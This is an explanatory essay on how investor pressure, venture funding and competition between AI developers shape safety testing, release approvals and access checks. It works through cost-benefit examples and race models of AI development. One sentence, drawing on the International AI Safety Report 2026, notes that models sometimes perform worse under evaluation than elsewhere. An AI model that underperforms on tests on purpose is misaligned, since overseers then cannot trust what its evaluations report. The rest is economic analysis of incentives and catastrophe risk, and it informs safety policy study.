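# How investor pressure and competition affect safety testing and permission checks at AI companies

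## What a company gains and loses by skipping a safety step

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves how long to test a new system, who must approve its release, and what data and software it may access once people use it. These safety practices, which are meant to prevent harm from the product, take money and often time. AI developers depend on investors who expect fast growth, and several developers are building similar systems at once. Economists have long asked whether a business under pressure to grow takes as much care as the people exposed to its product would want.

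Companies often face the choice of whether to skip a safety step near the end of development. A company may have a model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) that seems ready to sell, but one more test would delay its release by a month. The test might find something dangerous or nothing at all. During the delay, the company still has to pay salaries, customers have to wait, and another company may launch first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on AI risks, says that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

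### Tests and permission checks

Testing means running a system under controlled conditions to find out how it fails. A spreadsheet maker, for instance, reruns thousands of old calculations after each change to its program and looks for answers that have moved. A permission check settles, before an action happens, whether it may go ahead. There are three kinds:

- Release approval is a decision by a named person or body, inside or outside the company, that a system may be released. At many banks a committee has to sign off before a new version of the payments software goes live.
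- An access check is a control that verifies whether a user, a program or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating other software) may read data or take an action. An online document service runs one each time somebody opens a link to a private file.
- Consent is permission from the people who own data or whom the data describe. A phone app seeks it by asking before it copies the owner's contacts.

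Skipping a test or a release approval lets a company launch sooner. Leaving out an access check saves engineering work and spares users some interruptions, and not asking for consent gets the company data that some people would have refused to share. Being careful can also mean accepting lower performance or not building a product at all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the examples of a speed limit on self-driving cars and a facial recognition system that a company declines to build because it could undermine civil liberties.

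### The company's calculation

Suppose for now that a company cares only about profit. It will skip a step when

*saved expense + value of earlier release > added probability of harm × the company's own loss*

The added probability is the difference the step makes. If a serious failure has a 3 percent chance without the test and a 1 percent chance with it, the added probability is 2 percentage points. The company's own loss covers refunds, repairs, fines, damages and departing customers. (Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and do not find it plausible. People who work at and invest in these companies also care about what their products do to others, and that mostly pushes towards more care.)

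The company's own loss can be much smaller than the total harm, because part of the harm falls on people other than the company and its investors. Askell and colleagues point to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Buyers who hear about a fault can reduce the company's sales by choosing another car, but pedestrians have no such influence. With AI, even buyers may know little about the risk, since they can rarely judge for themselves how safe a complex model is.

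Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes others, though Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, noted that an injurer may be unable to pay for all the harm or may never be sued. When the victims are not customers, reputational losses seem to be smaller than one might hope. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran an earlier study of how share prices react when companies break environmental rules. Prices fell on the news, but neither the original data, from the 1980s and 1990s, nor newer data showed a significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in money terms but shrunk relative to the companies' market value. Pollution is an imperfect guide to AI, because an AI accident that hurts strangers might also drive away customers who use the same model.

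### Society's calculation

For society as a whole, all the harm matters, whoever suffers it. So does the benefit users get from having a useful product sooner. Customers whom the company merely takes from a rival drop out, because one firm's gain is the other's loss. Skipping the step is then worthwhile when

*saved expense + value of earlier release to everyone > added probability of harm × total harm*

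In this invented example, skipping a safety test is worthwhile for the company but not for society as a whole. The test costs $2 million and delays a release by a month. Releasing a month earlier would bring the company $10 million in profit, $4 million of it at rivals' expense, and would give users $8 million of benefit beyond what they pay. Skipping the test raises the chance of a serious failure from 1 to 3 percent. The failure would do $2 billion of harm, mostly to people who never used the product, and the company would bear $300 million of it.

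By skipping the step, the company gains $12 million (2 + 10) and takes on an expected loss of $6 million (2 percent of $300 million), so skipping is its best choice. Society as a whole gains $16 million (2 + 6 + 8) but takes on an expected harm of $40 million, for an expected net loss of $24 million.

Suppose only the kind of failure changes. The failure would now wipe paying customers' files and do $1 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $800 million through refunds, contract penalties and cancellations. Skipping the test still gains the company $12 million, but its expected loss is now $16 million. For society, the gain is $16 million and the expected loss is $20 million. The expected loss exceeds the gain for both, so nobody has to force the company to run the test.

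Real developers do not have numbers this precise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and no set of tests before release can anticipate every way of failing. The decision depends on how much skipping the step raises the probability of harm, which is the figure developers know least about. A manager who wants to launch can therefore settle on a low estimate without lying to anyone. Much of the effect of financial pressure may well come from lowering estimates of how much a test would help, without anyone openly deciding to accept a danger.

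A company can also be more restrictive than society would want. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision whether to let anyone download an AI system, and finds that developers can be too restrictive or too open. Keeping a system behind a paid service protects subscription revenue even where the restriction doesn't improve security. Giving it away can win users or undercut a competitor's product while third parties bear the harm from misuse. Neither a developer's caution nor its speed therefore proves whether it has weighed the public's interest.

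A company selling ordinary software can also delay a release too long. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a seller that can release a program with bugs and repair it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write for ten users as for ten million, so in a large market it is more profitable to release early and fix the bugs later. Even so, a monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

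### When a rival may release first

In the earlier example of a failure that wipes customers' files, running the test was better for both the company and society. Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and customers seldom switch once they have picked one. Releasing a month earlier is now worth $30 million to the company, $24 million of it at the rival's expense. Skipping the test gains the company $32 million against the same expected loss of $16 million, so it skips. Running the test is still better for society, because the extra $20 million only passes from one firm to another. If anything, society gains less from the earlier release than before, since users could turn to the rival's product in the meantime.

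A company may skip a safety step because others would bear part of the harm, or because it is competing with rivals, and the two reasons can add up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate their effects using a formal model of three AI developers. Gan attributes between 44 and 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest itself, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is.

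When Arora and colleagues add a rival to their software model, the firm with the more valuable product launches earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and spends more on patching. That may suit users of a word processor well, but it is worse for users when a bug causes damage that a patch cannot undo. A patch cannot recover stolen medical records or delete copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded.

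It is uncertain how much a company gains by being first. An early leader can lock in customers and scarce staff, but a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and from how the market and regulators respond. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that late entrants often do better, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first has at least a moderate advantage. A developer far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a close rival.

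### Checks that pay and checks that do not

Many safety steps are in a company's own interest, because failures hurt the company too. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In Tsoy's model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic ones, where the company's share of the loss is likely to be smallest. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also accepts that there is some profit motive to make AI safe, but worries that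 racing distorts it.

Evidence from finance suggests that more careful firms have fewer software failures. *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019, about 1.6 percent of which caused an incident. Firms whose oversight arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, and the regulator also credits more robust testing and planning. These are correlations, and well-run firms may simply be both more careful and more reliable.

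The same review raises doubts about release approval by committee. Committees approved over 90 percent of the major changes they examined, and at some firms they rejected none all year, yet 3.8 percent of major changes still caused an incident. The committees may still have helped, since staff may fix weak proposals before submitting them. But DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software, reports no evidence that formal approval by outsiders is associated with fewer failures. Slow approval led teams to release larger batches less often, which made each release riskier. Peer review and automated tests worked better. These findings concern routine changes that a company can usually reverse, so they are weak grounds for skipping outside review of a model with new and dangerous abilities.

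*The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that Microsoft researchers built to compare the expected cost of each test run with the expected cost of skipping it. Running a test uses machine time, at 3 cents a minute, and sometimes raises a false alarm, which costs $9.60 of an engineer's time to inspect. A ten-minute test that raised false alarms in 4 of its last 100 runs therefore costs about 68 cents to run. The expected cost of skipping it is the chance that it would have caught a real defect, multiplied by the cost of finding that defect later, when it holds up more engineers.

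Researchers replayed more than 26 months of work on Windows, Office and another Microsoft product, with over 37 million test runs, using a system that skipped tests to save money. The system cut the number of runs by half. Every test still ran at least once on every change before the software shipped. Skipping a test could delay the discovery of a defect but was not meant to let one through to customers, so it imposed almost no cost on anyone outside Microsoft.

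### Telling investor pressure from other causes

A missing test is weak evidence of anything by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of possible AI disasters, makes a similar point about competition: it does not invariably reduce safety, and its effects on testing, access or timing have to be established in the setting at hand. Investor pressure here means the influence of people who have funded a company, or whose money it hopes to get. It can take the form of an instruction, a deadline tied to funding, or a manager's own sense of what investors will reward. To say that it caused an omission, four things need to be true:

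1. The company left out or cut short an identifiable step that it had planned or promised, or that the law or its own rules required.
2. The people who made the decision knew the step was missing. If nobody noticed, the cause was error.
3. On what they knew at the time, the step was worth its cost to society. If it was not, skipping it was a sound judgment, whatever the motive.
4. Without the investors' money or expectations, the company would have taken the step.

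The fourth condition is the hardest to show. Board minutes, emails, sworn testimony or funding terms that tie money to a release date would be direct evidence. Without those, it can help to compare the same company before and after it took the money, or similar companies with different owners. It also matters whether the company did the skipped work once the deadline had passed. A launch shortly before a funding round is weak evidence, because fast-growing companies often launch products and raise money.

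Ordinary haste can look much like investor pressure from outside. A launch date may come from a trade show, a manager's bonus or an optimistic schedule that nobody revised. The effect of competition is even harder to separate from that of investors, because losing customers hurts a company whoever owns it, and a founder with no outside shareholders may be just as eager to be first. Investors are a separate cause only if they lead the company to put more weight on speed, or less on harm, than it otherwise would. Venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies in exchange for shares, may do this, because they expect most of their profit to come from a few big successes.

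What happened after the launch also does not show whether skipping the test was the right decision. In the invented cases above, 97 of every 100 companies that skipped the test would see no failure and might conclude that they had been right. Of the three that did fail, one would have failed even with the test. The decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it, which outsiders can seldom reconstruct. Companies rarely publish their board minutes, and a manager who already believes that investors want speed can act on that belief without written instructions.

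## How venture funding rewards risk

A venture capital fund raises money from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions, and later has to sell the shares it buys. Funds usually last 10 to 12 years, according to Pollman's *Adventure Capital*, a legal history of the industry written for a 2023 symposium. Before then, each company the fund has invested in has to find a buyer or list its shares on a stock market. A company that grows slowly and stays private brings the fund little return, even if it is a good business.

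A venture fund's managers typically receive an annual fee of 2 percent of the committed money, plus 20 percent of any profit, but they do not share the losses. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) compares the profit share to a stock option, because it is worth more when the results could vary more widely.

Venture funds depend heavily on a few big successes. Broughman and Wansley illustrate this with figures that Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published from an institution that had invested in many funds. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about twenty times its cost, and in the best funds about seventy times. Those top funds also had more investments that lost money than other funds did. This pattern dates back to the start of the industry. Pollman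 recounts that American Research & Development, founded in Boston in 1946, owed most of its gains over a quarter-century to one computer maker.

### A portfolio of ten companies

A hypothetical fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies that succeed or fail independently. If the companies grow carefully, each has an 80 percent chance of success, and a success pays the fund $20 million. If they grow as fast as they can, each has only a 10 percent chance, but a success pays the fund $300 million. A company that fails pays nothing.

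| | Careful growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company fails | 20% | 90% |
| Fund's expected proceeds | $160 million | $300 million |
| Chance that the fund loses money | under 1% | 35% |
| Managers' expected share of profit | $12 million | $47 million |

Fast growth nearly doubles the fund's expected proceeds, even though the typical company fails under it. The managers' expected share of the profit almost quadruples, partly because they don't share losses. If they had to cover a fifth of any loss, their expected share under fast growth would be $40 million. About one fund in three loses everything, but an institution with money in many funds can tolerate that.

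Risk here means only that a company's possible future values are more spread out. A huge advertising budget is risky in this sense, though it may hurt only the investors. The same arithmetic applies to skipping a safety test. Suppose skipping a test would let one of the fast-growing companies launch sooner and raise its chance of success from 10 to 11 percent, which is worth $3 million to the fund. Suppose it would also add a 1 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the company. That added danger costs the fund only about $0.3 million, because roughly nine times in ten the company would have failed anyway.

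Once the company has succeeded and the fund's stake is worth $300 million, the same 1 percent chance of ruin is an expected loss of $3 million for the fund. An investor in a successful company therefore has much more reason to be careful, and the pressure to skip a test should be strongest at companies that will probably fail. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders unless the company bears some of the cost.

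### Persuading a cautious founder

A founder usually has most of their wealth in one company and cannot spread the risk. Law professors Broughman and Wansley cite research in which about three quarters of founders received nothing when their investors cashed out. They argue that many founders would therefore rather grow carefully, and that investors use an unwritten bargain to persuade them to take more risk. The founder pursues a risky strategy, and in return the investor leaves them in charge, lets them sell some shares early, and helps them if the company fails, for example by arranging a job at a firm that takes over the staff.

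In one worked example, a company needs $20 million. On the careful path, it will be worth between $12 million and $75 million, with an average of $33 million. On the risky path, it has a 50% chance of being worth nothing and will otherwise be worth $50 million or $150 million, for an overall average of $50 million. The founder's satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so four times the money brings only twice the satisfaction. If the founder and investor hold the same kind of shares, this founder chooses the careful path.

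Venture investors nearly always buy preferred shares, though, which pay them back before the founder gets anything. After the investors take back their $20 million, the careful path leaves the founder with little or nothing in three of its four equally likely outcomes, so the founder does better by taking the riskier path.

The gamble pays the founder $30 million on average, but this founder would accept a guaranteed $12.75 million instead. Suppose the investor agrees to buy $2 million of the founder's shares midway if the company is doing well. The average payout stays at $30 million, but the guaranteed amount the founder would accept in its place rises to about $15.2 million. The early sale makes the risk easier for the founder to bear at no expected cost to the investor.

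The example shows that such a bargain can make sense, but not how common it is. Broughman and Wansley say they chose the numbers so that, without the early sale, the founder would be almost indifferent between an investor who promises to leave them in charge and one who might replace them.

### Investors as monitors

In the older account, which economists developed from 1990 onwards, investors restrain founders. A founder knows more about the company than its investors do, and may slack off or spend the investors' money on perks. Investors respond by paying founders mainly in shares, handing over the money in stages, sitting on the board and, if necessary, appointing a new chief executive. The evidence Broughman and Wansley cite for this view includes a survey in which venture investors spent about half their time monitoring companies, and a study that found that companies performed better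 after investors replaced a founder.

Several trends since then fit the newer account better. Venture investors controlled 37 percent of boards after a company's first major funding round in 2002, but 10 percent in 2017. Founders also keep their jobs longer. In a study from the 1990s, 40 percent of founding chief executives lost the job within forty months, compared with about 15 percent within four years at companies first funded between 2004 and 2014. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge other explanations, such as fiercer competition among funds for the best founders.

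Their evidence that investors actively encourage risk is more indirect. They cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, so they rely on investors' public recommendations and on behaviour that many funded companies share. They also cannot tell which safer strategies a company turned down. Their best-known cases, including Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, are well known because something went wrong.

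Pollman gives the law a larger role. Private companies in the United States escape most of the disclosure rules, shareholder lawsuits and short sellers that public companies face, and regulators often struggle to keep up with new products. She thinks this freedom suits experimentation, and she calls the venture industry "a jewel of the economy". The same freedom let FTX, once valued at $40 billion, operate without a board of directors. But Pollman finds it hard to tell whether start-ups pose distinctive risks to their customers, since older companies have also caused plenty of harm, including the opioid crisis. Some studies of workplace injuries do compare similar companies with different owners.

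The two accounts differ less on safety than one might expect. An investor who monitors a company does so to protect the investors' money. That investor would insist on a test if skipping it threatened the company's value, but might well call the same test a waste if only strangers were at risk.

### How pressure could reach a safety decision

Venture investors usually provide enough money for the next 12 to 24 months and agree with the founder on milestones to reach before the next round. If a launch is one of the milestones, a month of extra testing takes up a noticeable part of that time, which can discourage testing even if nobody mentions it. Large investments can also be tied to milestones. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing to the AI developer Anthropic, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches set levels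 of computing capacity. These terms reward growth, but they do not tie the money to a release date or to skipping any safety step.

Parker Conrad, who founded the insurance start-up Zenefits, recalled telling an investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. The investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits knowingly evaded legally required permission checks by letting salespeople sell insurance without licences, and Conrad created a program that helped employees skip training that regulators required. The public record does not show whether Zenefits would have obeyed the rules with a lower target. Broughman and Wansley, who tell the story, note that it is also unclear whether the board knew about the cheating when it approved Conrad's early sale of $10 million in shares.

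Some investors openly recommend shortcuts. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and partner at the venture firm Greylock, has advised start-ups in a hurry that they might invest less in security and wait for things to break before building quality assurance tools. He describes how PayPal put off dealing with illegal transactions while its volume was small. He sets limits on this advice and accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management. Such general advice to founders is good evidence of what some investors value, but only weak evidence about any particular missing test.

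A board seat gives an investor a vote and a regular chance to ask why a launch is late. The investor can also ask about safety, which may be why Pollman worries as much about investors being absent from the board as about their influence. Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit, so any pressure from Amazon would have to come through money and business ties.

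Staff often hold shares or options, so a researcher who objects to a release may be risking their own savings and their colleagues'. Many speak up anyway. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Signing was probably easier than objecting to their own employer's next launch would be, because a limit on every company would not give a rival the lead.

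A planned stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) gives managers a reason to show fast growth by a certain date. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that new models drive its revenue and that overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But a listing also forces a company to disclose risks. Anthropic used roughly 80 pages of its prospectus to describe risks and 48 to describe its business.

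Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, seems to think public shareholders would constrain its safety decisions. Pollman quotes him as saying in 2023 that OpenAI was better off private because it might have to make decisions that stock market investors "would view very strangely". In September 2026 he announced that OpenAI would not file for a listing that year, citing the danger from AI, according to Antena 3's *Acțiunile companiilor AI s-au prăbușit după apelul de a încetini dezvoltarea*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Financial Times*.

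### Who funds the leading AI developers

Leading AI developers are no longer much like the ten companies in the portfolio. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their existing businesses. Anthropic has had venture funds among its backers for years, but its investors also include cloud computing companies, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and, since its listing in November 2026, the general public.

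The venture funds have done about as well as venture theory would predict. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which relies partly on earlier press reports, puts Menlo Ventures' investment since 2023 at $1 billion and its stake at $14 billion. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to about $1.4 trillion, so for people who bought at the listing, a tenfold gain would require the company to be worth $14 trillion, about four times the value of Alphabet, Google's parent, that week. They can still lose everything they put in. With so much less to gain, they should be less willing to gamble than an early venture fund.

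Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, in non-voting shares. Amazon's stake is worth about 5 percent of Amazon's own market value, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* (2026). Amazon could therefore survive a total loss, much as a fund survives the failure of one company, though losing more than $100 billion would hurt. Both companies also sell computing to Anthropic and offer competing models. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google gain when people use Anthropic's models more, whatever happens to its share price, so they have a reason to favour growth apart from the investment returns a venture fund seeks.

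A sovereign fund's behavior is harder to predict. It may be able to wait far longer for returns than a venture fund, but that alone does not make it care about safety. In a later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, Pollman includes sovereign funds among the newer kinds of investor whose effects on start-ups raise further open questions.

The threat of withholding the next round has also weakened in Anthropic's case. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors lose this leverage once a company can fund its own growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it has promised to spend far more than that on computing, so it may have to keep growing quickly even if no shareholder insists. Less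 is public about OpenAI's finances, but its largest backers include the Japanese group SoftBank, which owns about 13 percent.

Catherine Bracy, a critic of the venture industry, told Hendrix (2025) in *How Venture Capital Warps the World* that Altman had told her OpenAI's unusual structure was meant to protect the technology from investors' influence. When she spoke to Hendrix, OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company, and she doubted that the protection would last. Her account shows that Altman expected pressure from investors, but not that any investor had asked for shorter safety tests.

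### When investors want more caution

Investors can lose a fortune in a scandal, as FTX's backers did when it collapsed within days. Anthropic warned its future shareholders that a serious accident with any developer's AI could damage Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A shareholder who owns part of several AI developers would have even more reason to worry, since one accident could hurt all of them at once. The arithmetic of the invented portfolio implies that a stake worth billions should make its owner much more careful than a small, long-shot bet would.

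It is unclear how much caution this encourages. Anthropic said that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable AI but, as Wang and Soni report, it also said that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. The company must divide limited funds between safety, computing and staff. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors may value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent, according to Antena 3. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that SoftBank's shareholders expected to lose more from a slowdown than they would gain from the added safety.

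Investors can profit from a company despite its scandals. The venture firm Benchmark made $5.8 billion on Uber, which for years spied on regulators and ignored credible complaints of sexual harassment. Benchmark also made hundreds of millions of dollars on WeWork, which had to abandon its stock market listing.

Uber is the clearest documented case of an investor demanding restraint. In 2017 Benchmark sued to remove Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder, because his conduct was reducing the value of its multibillion-dollar stake. Benchmark said it had never sued a founder before. Other founders and investors criticised the firm, and one founder said he would not take its money. Venture firms need a good reputation with founders to invest in the next promising company, so an investor who wants a company to slow down has good reason to ask in private, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

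## Economic models of competition and safety

A developer that needed no outside money would still worry about a rival launching first. Economists model this competition as a race, in which finishing before a rival brings a large extra reward. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they make it easy to see which assumptions lead to which conclusions. Fairly modest changes in the assumptions can switch the effect of competition from threatening safety to encouraging developers to invest in it.

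### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

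Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures what the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company can have an e of 1 without hating its rivals if it cares only about profit and would earn nothing after losing.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

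*s = µ / (e × n)*

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as the number of teams or their hostility rises. They increase with µ, because when skill decides the race, cutting corners brings little advantage.

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to make up for it. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead over the second team, divided by e, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

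| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone knows every team's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, and with each team knowing only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. The chance falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

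In the model, cutting corners helps a team win by assumption, and this is the assumption one would most want to check at a real company. Teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's caution or haste.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

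When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that fear of coming second leads rivals to undervalue waiting. It cites AI companies that closed their safety teams, though companies also close teams for other reasons.

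More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. By that logic, a large investment could make a developer safer if it had one or two rivals and more dangerous if it had ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower. They suggest that this kind of race is one reason the heads of AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A limit on everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

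### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow development without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and it can respond to the other's choices. A firm's capability is its total development so far.

In the model, safety is a threshold that represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. It rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, no disaster can occur. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time if none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whoever caused it. The firms lose nothing else, so harm to the public does not affect their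 decisions.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so if both develop at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. The firms discount future profit at rate r. Pacing generally means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. In this model, it means that both firms advance at speed g, the same speed as the threshold.

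The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard has the same value λ at any distance above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and each is earning 1 a year. If both race forever, profit grows at α − β while discounting and risk wear it down at r + λ. The value of the whole stream is

*1 / (r − α + β + λ)*

If both pace forever, profit grows more slowly but there is no risk, so the value is

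*1 / (r − g(α − β))*

If r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing is worth 10 years, so both firms prefer to race. At a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth only 5 years, and both would prefer to pace. The two are worth the same at a hazard of 0.10.

A hazard rate of 0.05 a year gives a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms still prefer to race because they stand to lose only their own profits.

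At the higher hazard, the comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but not which one they will get. Suppose a firm expects its rival to race regardless. If they start level, slowing down loses the firm business without making it safer, because the rival's system then sets the hazard. A firm that is already ahead can remove the danger by holding at the threshold, but only until its rival catches up. Each unit of capability the firm forgoes costs it α, whereas it would cost only α − β if the rival slowed down too. The equilibrium therefore depends on α as well as on α − β.

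For strategies that depend only on where the firms and the threshold currently stand, Fudenberg and Koh prove three results, given here for the constant-hazard case:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm could abandon pacing and do better, however its rival responded.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. What happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
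- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and a plan of always racing is not. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

The table applies these results to two pairs of α and β with the same difference.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria if α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | Equilibria if α = 0.25, β = 0.05 |
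|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |

In the first pair, a firm's profit depends heavily on how it compares with its rival, and both firms can keep racing even though they regret it. In the second pair, profit depends much less on that comparison, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard.

The incentive to keep racing can be slight. In one of the paper's examples, where both equilibria exist, a leader that tries slowing down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. Firms can also sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach.

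In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater or safety research is faster. It is also easier for more patient firms if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because they give more weight to the greater dangers late in a race. But if capability is already far above the threshold, a leader may keep racing because the lost growth and the danger while waiting for safety to catch up would be too great.

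### What rivals can see

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance late. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a firm can race in secret during the lag and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, their formula implies that pacing survives lags of up to about 2.4 years. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile, it survives lags of only up to about five months. Pacing can survive even a long lag if the hazard is high enough, but it fails at any lag if the hazard is too low. The economists conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR working inside the company.

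This result is compatible with the earlier finding that teams take more risks when they know more, because the two models are about different information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how skilled its rivals are before making its only choice, and it has reason to drop precautions if a rival is close in skill. When firms choose repeatedly, each can also see whether the other is holding back and respond by doing the same.

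*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines this more closely. It models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition cannot push them past the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would never advance again.

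In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of development time, regardless of how the firms split the market. If they always split it evenly, development stops after 1.0 units of time. If a lead of one unit instead gives the leader 73 percent of the market, development stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

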